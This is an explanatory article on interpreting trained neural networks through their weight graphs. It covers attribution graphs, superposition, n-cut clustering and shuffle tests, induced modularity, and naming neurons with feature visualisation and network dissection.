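# Weight graphs of trained neural networks: which summaries people can understand

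## What a weight graph is and what counts as understanding it

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units and the connections between them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection, called its weight. Anyone with access to a trained network can draw it as a weight graph, with the units as nodes and the weights as edges.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms trained networks have learned. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes an ambitious hope in the field, which is to read a network the way one reads a computer program. The full weight graph is too large and tangled for that, so researchers summarise it. A good summary has to reflect what the network does and also be something a person can understand, and a summary can do either without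 the other.

### A small network in words

Take a network whose input is three pixels in a row, each with a brightness from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). Behind the pixels sit two neurons, A and B, and behind those a single output. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by the weight of that connection and adds up the results. If the sum is positive the neuron passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero, a cut-off known as a ReLU. Neuron A has a weight of 1 from the left pixel and −1 from the middle one. Neuron B has a weight of 1 from the right pixel and −1 from the middle one. The output adds the two:

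A = max(0, left − middle)
B = max(0, right − middle)
output = A + B

So the output is high when the middle pixel is darker than its neighbours. Neurons at the same depth form a layer, and a neuron's activation is the number it passes on for a given input. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. According to Goodfire, an interpretability company, the field has so far focused mainly on activations.

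The weight graph of this network has six nodes and six edges, four of weight 1 and two of weight −1. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) instead uses the absolute value of each weight, so all six edges would have weight 1.

Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture. A channel is one neuron and all its copies across the image, and Filan treats each channel as a single node. A grid of weights, five by five for instance, then connects two channels, with one weight for each relative position.

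Language models are usually transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Their MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process information at one token's position, and their attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Each attention layer has several parallel heads, and each head computes how much a position should draw on each earlier one. The residual stream is a list of numbers at each position that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. A neuron in an early layer can therefore affect one in any later layer, even though no stored weight connects them. Researchers compute the strength of this link by multiplying the matrices between the two neurons, and call the result a virtual weight.

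### One graph for every input, or one graph per input

When only the left pixel in the small network's input is bright, A has an activation of 1, B has 0, and all the influence runs from the left pixel through A to the output. When only the right pixel is bright, the influence runs through B instead. An attribution graph shows which units influenced which on one particular input, so these two inputs have different attribution graphs, although the network's weight graph is the same for both.

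In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs for language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An edge's strength is its source's activation multiplied by the weight, so an edge disappears when its source is inactive, and each prompt needs its own graph. One graph traces how a model completed the acronym NDAG when given the name of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group".

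An attribution graph does not exist until somebody supplies an input, which limits its use for predicting what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried. Filan is interested in the subject because two networks can behave identically throughout training and then pursue different goals in other situations. He cites agents that learned to reach an object that always stood in one place. When the object was somewhere else, they still went to that place. Ameisen and colleagues also regard their own graphs as a step short of their goal, which is a set of understandable units with understandable edges that hold on every input.

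The weight graph, however, does not show which weights matter on real data. A weight between two units that are never active together affects nothing, yet it appears in the graph as prominently as any other. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) makes the more general point that a weight matrix can be split into parts in many ways, and the weights alone do not determine which parts correspond to something the model does on real data. Attention adds another difficulty, because how much information a head moves between two positions depends on the text. Several methods that start from the weights therefore also use data to decide which edges to keep.

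### Why nobody can read the raw graph

The obvious obstacle to understanding a weight graph is its size. Filan notes that modern networks can have trillions of parameters (the learned numbers, mostly weights) and that a single neuron can have connections to more than 10,000 others. Including virtual weights can make the graph much larger. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and it had about 331 million virtual weights. The usual remedy is to look only at the largest weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) do this in *Visualizing Weights*, but say they do not know how much the many small weights matter.

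If size were the only difficulty, people might be able to understand a large weight graph with enough patience. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, with examples from the image classifier InceptionV1. They came to believe that most neurons, or failing that some combinations of neurons, have a meaning a person can grasp. But they also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images computed to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all of them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time.

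Why would training produce such units? InceptionV1 offers a clue. In one of its layers a neuron detects cars fairly cleanly, from windows above and wheels below. In the next layer the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature here is some property of the input, such as the presence of a car, and a direction is a particular mixture of neurons.)

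A little geometry shows why this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the task calls for three features. Draw the features as three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and write *a*, *b* and *c* for how strongly each is present. A later neuron that measures the layer's activations along the first arrow gets

*a* − *b*/2 − *c*/2

If only the second feature is present, the sum is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, so there is no error. If the first and second are both present at full strength, the neuron gets 1/2 where it should get 1. The arrangement causes little error overall as long as the features seldom occur together, which is the condition Olah and colleagues give for cars and dogs. It works better in more dimensions, because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

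The terms with −1/2 connect unrelated features and exist only because those features share space. Turner and colleagues call such a virtual weight an interference weight when it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Interference weights would remain even if someone found a perfect set of features, so finding the right nodes does not by itself make the edges easy to interpret.

### Names for the parts

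Even a small, untangled weight graph would be a wiring diagram whose parts are numbered but not named. Voss and colleagues compare the problem to reverse engineering a compiled program, where one has the instructions but must name the variables before the instructions make sense. They also compare it to neuroscience, where a map of which neurons connect to which does not give the strength or even the sign of the connections. Researchers studying artificial networks have the connections, their strengths and their signs, but do not know what the nodes represent.

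In InceptionV1, a five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation, and the strong positive weights lie along a curve. A reader needs to know what the two channels detect to see from these 25 numbers that the later detector responds where short pieces of curve line up along a longer one.

Pictures and example inputs are attractive as names because a person can look at them and judge, but the judgement can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers below 100, a task small enough to check every feature against every possible sum, which few other subjects allow. They found they had made many mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

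Researchers have developed five main kinds of summary in answer to these difficulties:

- Clusters of neurons: *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) uses spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a graph, to find sets of neurons with strong weights inside each set and weak ones between sets.
- Neurons with pictures: each node gets a feature visualisation, an image computed to activate it as strongly as possible, and the reader follows the weights from picture to picture.
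- Graphs of learned features: a separately trained tool finds directions in the network's activations, each meant to stand for one concept, and these replace the neurons as nodes.
- Networks trained with few connections: Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, force most weights to zero during training, down to about one non-zero weight in a thousand.
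- Parameter components: Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights into pieces that add up to the original network, with only a few of the pieces needed on any one input.

### Three tests

**Is the structure more than chance would give?** A clustering algorithm returns clusters for any graph, even a random one, and any unevenness in the weights makes some divisions look better than others. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* therefore compares each trained network with 50 shuffled copies, made by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but changes their arrangement. A network has a 1 in 51 chance, just under 2%, of scoring better than all 50 by luck. To test a single group of neurons, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares it with random groups of the same size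 from the same layer. However, a division that scores better than every shuffle can still group neurons that do unrelated work.

**Does ablation change behaviour as expected from the summary?** Ablation means removing a unit or weight, or fixing its value, to see how the output changes. When B is set to zero in the small network, the output responds only when the left pixel is brighter than the middle one, as expected from its weight graph. In larger networks the choice of replacement value matters, since a unit may hardly ever take the value zero. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, which freezes each removed unit at its average activation over the training data. They tested a circuit, a small set of nodes and edges said to carry out one behaviour, by ablating everything outside it. The behaviour stayed intact, so the circuit was sufficient. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged the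 behaviour, so the circuit was also necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter standard, that it should be possible to remove any combination of the pieces a summary treats as unneeded on some input, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. Otherwise the errors from removing two pieces might cancel, making the summary look better than it is.

Ablation is also the main way to check whether a summary is faithful, meaning that it matches how the network computes its answers as well as the answers themselves. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same features in a language model and in the simplified stand-in they used to build their graphs. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences compounded over further layers. A weak effect is harder to interpret than a strong one,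 because when several mechanisms contribute to a result in parallel, removing one may change little even though the network uses it. Ablation scores can also change a lot with seemingly minor changes in how the researcher ablates.

**Can a reader use the summary to predict something new?** Some researchers would judge interpretability by benchmarks, and others by user studies. Olah and colleagues propose judging it by the standard of natural science. Under that standard, a claim about a circuit should be falsifiable, so someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing the weights will change.

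Gao and colleagues give a good example with a model trained on Python code. They traced how it computes whether to close a list with one bracket or two, and found that it averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The full, unpruned model did make this error. They had trained the model themselves and had spent about a day on a circuit of seven nodes and four edges.

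## Building the graph and finding clusters of neurons

One way to shrink a weight graph is to treat a group of neurons as a single part. If a network divided into a dozen groups with only weak connections between them, a person could study one group at a time, as a programmer can read one module of a large program. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and five colleagues looked for such groups using only the weights.

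### Turning weights into edges

The team's graph of an MLP has a node for each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs. Most of their MLPs have 784 pixels, four hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 256 neurons each, and ten outputs, which makes 1,818 nodes. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its weight is the absolute value of the learned weight between them. The graph leaves out any neuron that has no connections left.

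For a convolutional network, the team includes only the channels of the hidden convolutional layers in the graph. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights connecting them (the grid's L1 norm). For example, a three-by-three grid with 1s in the left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right responds to a vertical boundary between light and dark. In the graph, it becomes one edge of weight 6. The team also tried the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squares) and got similar results.

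Many convolutional networks include batch normalisation, which divides each channel's values by their typical spread during training and then multiplies them by a learned factor, γ. The team scales the weights in the same way so that the edges include its effect.

The resulting graph omits the signs of the weights. In the three-pixel network described earlier, neuron A computes the left pixel minus the middle one, and a neuron that computed left plus middle would have exactly the same edges. The graph also omits biases, the learned constants that neurons add to their sums before the ReLU cut-off. A very negative bias can keep a neuron's output at zero on every input, even though the neuron's edges look as strong as any others. Apart from the spread used in batch normalisation, the graph contains no information about the data.

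A practical reason to drop the signs is that the score below divides by sums of edge weights, which could be zero if some weights were negative. But dropping them can lose important information. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network to pick the stronger of two noisy signals, with each neuron restricted to sending out only positive or only negative weights. Two groups of neurons formed, one for each signal. The weights were mostly positive within each group and mostly negative between them, so each group strengthened itself and suppressed the other. With absolute values, two groups that suppress each other strongly could look like one. To measure structure in larger task sets, Wang and colleagues used a version of spectral clustering for directed graphs and a score that takes the signs into account.

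### Scoring a division

A small example network has inputs x1 and x2, hidden neurons h1 and h2, and outputs y1 and y2. The edges x1–h1, h1–y1, x2–h2 and h2–y2 have weight 1, and the edge h2–y1 has weight 0.3. The graph is two chains joined by a weak edge, and a sensible score should favour cutting that edge.

The team's score is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which Shi and Malik introduced in 2000. It needs two other quantities. The degree of a neuron is the total weight of its edges, and the volume of a set of neurons is the sum of their degrees:

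degree(*i*) = sum of the weights of all edges at neuron *i*

vol(*X*) = sum of degree(*i*) over all neurons *i* in *X*

If W(*X*) is the total weight of the edges that lead out of *X*, the n-cut of a division into *k* clusters is

n-cut = W(*X*₁)/vol(*X*₁) + W(*X*₂)/vol(*X*₂) + … + W(*X*ₖ)/vol(*X*ₖ)

In the example, grouping y1 with h1 gives the clusters {x1, h1, y1} and {x2, h2, y2}. Only the 0.3 edge connects them, and each cluster has a volume of 4.3, so the n-cut is 0.3/4.3 + 0.3/4.3 = 0.14. If y1 is grouped with h2 instead, an edge of weight 1 connects the clusters, their volumes are 3 and 5.6, and the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/5.6 = 0.51. A lower n-cut is better, so y1 belongs with h1.

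Dividing by volume discourages clusters that are very uneven in size. If the score were just the total weight of the cut edges, the lowest-scoring cut would often separate a single weakly connected neuron from the rest. Under n-cut, a cluster of one neuron adds 1 to the score, the maximum for any cluster, because all of its edges lead to other clusters.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, *k*, gives a probability. If we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edges attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight, this is the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster. (An edge with both ends inside the cluster counts twice.) With 12 clusters, the number the team usually used, a random division into equal parts would have an n-cut of about 11, since about eleven-twelfths of each cluster's edge weight would lead to other clusters.

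### Finding a good division

Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the division with the lowest n-cut. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, in which neurons can have intermediate values instead of belonging wholly to one cluster, and then rounds the answer off. The steps are:

1. Build the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹(D − A), where the matrix A holds the edge weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal. When this matrix multiplies a list of numbers, one per neuron, it subtracts from each neuron's number the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
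2. Find the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list that comes out of this multiplication as a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiple.
3. Use the *k* eigenvectors as coordinates, so that each neuron becomes a point in a *k*-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, a standard algorithm that places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, and adjusts the centres until they settle.

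A small eigenvalue means that every neuron's number is close to the average of its neighbours' numbers. Neurons with strong edges between them therefore end up with similar coordinates, and k-means puts them together. In the example, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it does not help. The second one, scaled so that h1 has the value 1, is

x1: 1.13, h1: 1.00, y1: 0.64, h2: −0.87, x2: −0.98, y2: −0.98

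The positive numbers pick out one chain and the negative numbers the other, with y1 on the same side as h1.

The researcher has to choose the number of clusters, *k*, and the choice can affect the results. Besides 12 clusters, the team tried 2, 4, 7 and 10 on pruned MLPs, comparing each network with 320 shuffled copies. The results for 4, 7 and 10 agreed with those for 12. But with two clusters, none of the 40 networks scored better than all its shuffled copies. The team conjectures that the findings hold for any number of clusters that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

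### Comparing with shuffled networks

The shuffle test described earlier matters for n-cut because cutting near-zero weights adds little to the score wherever they are, so having many of them lowers it. For convolutional networks, the team shuffled the weights after turning the grids into edges, which amounts to moving whole grids between pairs of channels. For six large published image classifiers, the team used 100 shuffles instead of 50. It also ran k-means from 100 random starting points instead of the usual ten, because the clusters in these networks were less stable.

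Shuffling all the weights also destroys the pattern of which connections exist. In a pruned network, where the team has removed the weakest weights, that pattern alone might explain why the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. To check, the team also shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern intact. These copies had lower n-cuts than the ordinary shuffles, so the pattern does matter. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the placement of strong and weak weights among the surviving connections matters too.

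### Which networks have clusters

The team trained networks on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and ten kinds of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). In some runs they pruned away 90% of the weights near the end of training. In some they used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, and in others they added an L1 or L2 penalty, both of which discourage large weights. The six published classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A selection of the results, with 12 clusters throughout:

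| Network and data | Training | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat every shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP, MNIST | L1 penalty, pruned | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
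| Small convolutional, MNIST | L2 penalty | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | as published | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | as published | 4.125 | 4.185 | 1 of 1 |

The results for MLPs are the most consistent. Without an L1 or L2 penalty, each of the 20 networks trained on digits or clothing had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, both before and after pruning. Pruning lowered the n-cut, and dropout lowered it further. The effect of dropout is surprising, because randomly removing inputs during training might be expected to make neurons spread their weights widely. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work that used four clusters, had already reported this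 effect. It also included MLPs trained on CIFAR-10, where the results were less consistent. Without dropout, only one of those ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs.

Convolutional networks gave different results. In the small ones, pruning did not increase clusterability relative to the shuffles, while the L2 penalty increased it a great deal, but only before pruning. Most VGGs, which are deeper convolutional networks, were no more clusterable than their shuffles on CIFAR-10. Two of the ten training set-ups combined dropout with pruning, and nine of their ten networks were more clusterable than every shuffle. In the other eight set-ups, one of 40 networks was.

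All six ImageNet models passed the test. Five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than all but about one. ResNet-50's n-cut was only about 1.4% below the average of its shuffles, but this is strong evidence because the shuffles hardly differed from one another. ResNet-50 and its shuffles all had n-cuts of about 4, compared with 8 or 9 for the MLPs. Depth is probably much of the reason, since grouping consecutive layers can give a deep network a low n-cut even after shuffling within layers.

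For the MLPs, dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the typical share of a cluster's edge weight that leads outside it. That share is about 85% before training. In the pruned MNIST networks it is 74%, or 70% with dropout. These networks' clusters are distinguishable from chance, but most of their edge weight still leads outside them, so nobody could understand one cluster while ignoring the rest. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

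### When the score misleads

The team found that some MLPs trained with the L2 penalty had an n-cut of nearly zero because a few tiny groups of neurons had become effectively disconnected from the rest. If eleven of the twelve clusters are such fragments, and the twelfth contains nearly the whole network, hardly any edge weight crosses between clusters and every term in the n-cut is close to zero. Dividing by volume does not prevent this, because a fragment with no outside connections scores zero however small it is. The team retrained these networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, reasoning that the low scores did not reflect most of the network. The reported figures for L2 therefore leave out some of the networks that training produced.

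Fragments may also explain some of the strangest numbers in the table, such as the average of 2.72 for the shuffled MLPs with an L1 penalty. This penalty pushes most weights towards zero and leaves a few large ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights across the layer, where they can form isolated pairs and short chains that are easy to separate. If so, a trained network with some real structure can still fail the shuffle test because its shuffled versions contain many fragments.

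### Why clusters appear

To test whether training produces clusters whatever the data, the team trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the n-cuts stayed where they had been at the start of training. After pruning they fell, but only to the level of their shuffles. The team then reduced the set to 3,000 random images and trained for longer. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised every label and had lower n-cuts than all of their shuffles, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15 for the shuffles.

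Clusters seem to come from learning, even when a network only memorises noise. Networks that memorised random labels were about as clusterable as those that learned to recognise digits or clothing. Random labels contain no meaningful sub-tasks, so finding clusters is not enough to show that a network has learned any.

Other experiments used tasks with separable parts. In the "halves" datasets, each input is two images squeezed side by side. In one version, both images belong to the same class, and the network has to name it. In the other, the images are unrelated, and the correct answer is the last digit of the sum of their class numbers. A network could solve the second version by using some neurons for the left image and others for the right, then combining the results. The team therefore expected clearer clusters in that version.

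The prediction held for digits. After pruning, networks trained on unrelated halves had an average n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles, and all five had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles. Networks trained on matching halves averaged 8.92 against 9.04, and three of the five had a lower n-cut than every shuffle. For clothing, the prediction held only relative to the shuffles, because the raw n-cut was higher for unrelated halves (8.64) than for matching ones (8.45).

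Other tasks gave mixed results. MLPs that learned to compute 512 polynomials at once, all sums of the same few terms, had clear clusters, with an n-cut of 8.01 against 9.30 after pruning. But when the team mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines, expecting a separate region of the network for each, the n-cuts fell between those for digits alone and lines alone. The convolutional version of the halves experiment put the two images in separate input channels. After pruning, none of those networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Filan concludes that no simple theory predicts which datasets will produce clusters.

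### Training a network to have clusters

If ordinary training produces only weak clusters, a researcher can encourage stronger ones. The simpler of the team's two methods changes the starting weights. It gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then multiplies every weight between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and every weight between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. These factors leave the average size of a layer's weights unchanged. Training then proceeds as usual.

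In MLPs this worked very well. After pruning, the digit networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffles, with no loss of accuracy. At 5.75, a little under half of a typical cluster's edge weight led outside it. In convolutional networks, a milder version of the same change had much less effect, and no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. The tags were random, so the low n-cut in the MLPs shows that training preserved much of a structure the researchers had imposed. We can't tell from the n-cut whether each group then took on a job of its own.

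The other method adds a penalty to the training objective. If a graph is in *k* separate pieces, its normalised Laplacian has *k* eigenvalues equal to zero. The Cheeger inequalities extend this to graphs that are nearly separate, showing that the lower the *k*th smallest eigenvalue, the more easily the graph divides into *k* parts. The eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so training can lower them while reducing the network's errors. The team penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues in a small MLP that classified digits shrunk to seven by seven pixels.

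After pruning, the average n-cut was 5.51 with the penalty and 7.11 without it. Seven of the ten penalised networks had lower n-cuts than all their shuffles, compared with four of the ten unpenalised ones. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* describes the loss of accuracy as small, but in the pruned networks it was almost four percentage points, from 93.4% to 89.6%. Before pruning, there was no loss of accuracy, and the penalised networks had lower n-cuts than the unpenalised ones, but on average their n-cuts were higher than those of their own shuffles.

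Researchers have since found other ways to encourage clusters. *Brain-inspired modular training*, a method from 2023, penalises a network for long connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the method to networks that learn by trial and error, and adds ways to extract the resulting modules and work out their functions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) bases its regularisation on noise that grows with a neuron's activation. It looks for modules using the eigenvectors of a graph Laplacian, as Filan's team did, but works one layer at a time and groups neurons that draw on similar inputs.

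### Same network, different clusters

The eigenvalue penalty has a loophole. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's bias and incoming weights by ten multiplies its activation by ten. Dividing its outgoing weights by ten then leaves the next layer's input unchanged, so the network gives the same output on every input even though its weight graph has changed.

In the two-chain example, apply this to h1. The edge x1–h1 now has weight 10, and h1–y1 has weight 0.1. The scores become:

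| Where y1 goes | Original n-cut | n-cut after rescaling h1 |
|---|---|---|
| With h1 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| With h2 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Before the change, the division with the lower score grouped y1 with h1. Now it groups y1 with h2, because cutting the edge to h1 adds less to the score than cutting the edge to h2. Spectral clustering makes the same switch: y1's entry in the second eigenvector goes from 0.64 to −3.1, which puts it on the same side as h2. The new division has a better score but describes the network less well, because x1 still influences y1 as strongly as before (10 × 0.1 = 1), while the influence of x2 is still only 0.3.

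Training a network to lower its eigenvalues could lead to this kind of rescaling instead of making the network more modular. To prevent that, the team normalises the weights after every training step. For each hidden neuron, they rescale the incoming weights and the bias so that their squares add up to 2, then adjust the outgoing weights so that the network still computes the same function. Any two networks that differ only by this kind of rescaling then have the same graph. In the example, if the biases are zero, the sensible division now gets the better score in both versions of the network, with 0.10 when y1 is beside h1 and 0.33 when y1 is beside h2.

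Normalising makes the answer consistent, but √2 is a convention, which the team chose to suit a common way of setting starting weights. Before any rescaling, each hidden neuron in the example had an incoming weight of 1, and the scores were 0.14 and 0.51. With √2, the same network has scores of 0.10 and 0.33.

The team describes this step only for networks trained with the penalty. The graphs of the other MLPs use the learned weights directly, so their n-cuts depend partly on how training happened to divide magnitude between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. The shuffle test does not remove this dependence, because it scatters a neuron's unusually large incoming weights across the layer, whereas in the trained network they all connect to that neuron.

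### Other ways to group neurons

N-cut comes from research on dividing images and graphs. Network science has a similar tool, community detection, which often relies on a score called modularity. Modularity is the share of edge weight inside the groups minus the share expected by chance given each node's degree. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) restates a 2010 proof that, if each group's contribution to modularity is divided by the group's volume, the grouping with the highest total also has the lowest n-cut.

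Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, applied community detection to neural networks several years before Filan's team began. They pointed out that most such methods look for groups with many internal connections, whereas neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other. So they worked layer by layer and grouped neurons that connect to the same neurons in the layers before and after. Their method first counts a connection as present if the absolute value of its weight exceeds a threshold. A statistical procedure then finds the grouping that best accounts for the pattern of connections. Finally, the method replaces the connections between two groups with a single "bundled" connection if enough of the possible ones are present.

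To test the method, they trained one large network on data generated by three independent small networks, and recovered the three parts. The recovery remained nearly correct when they added up to seven links between the small networks. A follow-up, *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), identified which inputs and outputs each group was related to, again with three independent networks as the known answer.

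It is harder to tell whether the groups are right on real data. Watanabe and colleagues trained a network on statistics about Japanese municipalities and obtained a diagram small enough to read. In the diagram, one group of outputs (births, deaths, marriages, divorces, unemployment and industrial workers) depended on a group of inputs that included migration and the number of households. They acknowledged that what a reader learns from such a diagram depends on the analyst as well as the data, and that only some groups stayed the same when the settings changed. Networks with clearer groups usually made smaller errors on new examples in the artificial data, but there was almost no such relationship in the municipal data (correlation −0.03).

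Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, also used tasks whose parts they knew, and found that ordinary training often does not reveal those parts. In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two other outputs only on the last two. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, they multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added the products. Rescaling a neuron does not affect this measure, because the changes on its two sides cancel. In networks with one hidden layer, inputs had stronger connections to the outputs that depended on them than to the other outputs. In networks with two or three hidden layers, a statistical test did not distinguish the two kinds of connection, although the networks had learned the task perfectly.

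To fix this, they prune a network as much as they can without losing accuracy. They remove whole neurons first and then single weights, retraining after each round. The order matters because pruning weights alone tends to remove a few connections from every neuron, and leaves more neurons in use than the task needs. In the sparse network that remains, they group the neurons in each layer by which later neurons they can reach, and merge groups in adjacent layers when most of the groups' connections are to each other.

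When a network had to recognise two handwritten digits at once, this procedure found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder task that fed the two digits into three logical functions, it usually found a module for each function. However, it separated the two digits only in deeper networks, and it often lumped the middle layers together. Even in simpler tasks, the result depended on depth. For the same logical function, Patil and colleagues recovered the full hierarchy of sub-functions from deep networks, but in shallower ones several sub-functions merged into a single module.

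All these methods assign whole neurons to groups, which is a limitation if a network spreads each job over many neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, using activations instead of weights. They looked for two parts of a network such that removing either one damages one task and spares the other, and scored each division on how well it did this. In networks with the tanh activation function, groups of neurons scored at most 0.08 on a pair of unrelated tasks, while groups of directions in the activation space, each a mixture of many neurons, scored up to 0.47. In networks with softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, groups of neurons were enough to separate the tasks, with a score of 0.59.

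## Naming neurons with pictures and reading the weights between them

Clustering reduces the number of parts a reader has to study but doesn't show what any part does. The Circuits project, a series of articles about image classifiers, appeared in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. Its researchers instead kept individual neurons as the nodes, named them, and then read the weights between them. Most of their examples come from InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons. Distill considered this few enough for a group to study one by one.

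### Computing a picture

The names in this work are mostly feature visualisations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the method as generating examples of what a network, or some part of it, is looking for. It resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the chosen neuron's activation.
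3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect that activation.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

In the three-pixel network described earlier, neuron A computes the left pixel minus the middle one. Suppose the starting brightnesses are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. Brightening the left pixel or darkening the middle one raises A's activation, while the right pixel has no effect, so the procedure ends at 1, 0 and 0.5. The first two numbers match what the neuron detects. The third is left over from the starting noise, but someone who saw only the final picture could mistake it for part of what the neuron detects.

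Because the procedure can adjust thousands of pixels, it often produces patterns that excite the neuron strongly but nobody can recognise. Researchers therefore push the image towards natural-looking ones, for instance by blurring it or by shifting, rotating and rescaling it a little at each step. The finished picture depends on these choices as well as on the neuron.

### Names from real data

A simpler way to name a neuron is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. These images show what activates the neuron in practice, but not which part of each image is responsible. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied an InceptionV1 neuron that they believe detects curves of one orientation. Many of its top images were of clocks, so a reader might have called it a clock detector. To check, they multiplied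 each activation in the previous layer by its weight to the neuron, then made a feature visualisation of the result. This showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the images.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming. They used a collection of images called Broden, in which labels mark the pixels that belong to each of many concepts. Their method compares the area where a neuron responds with the area labelled for each concept, and names the neuron after the best match. The score is the intersection over union:

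IoU = area where the neuron responds and the concept is present ÷ area where either is true

In a network trained to classify scenes, one neuron matched "train" with an IoU of 0.29, although the training labels named only scenes, not objects. Bau and colleagues display 30 neurons from three networks, with scores from 0.06 to 0.29, so even the best of these names fits loosely. The method can also only assign names from its list, and giving only the best match hides anything else the neuron responds to.

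Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are a good choice of node. They gradually replaced a layer's neurons with random mixtures of them, and found that fewer of the resulting units matched a concept. However, a neuron's name can become out of date when the network is retrained. When they retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, a dog detector became a waterfall detector.

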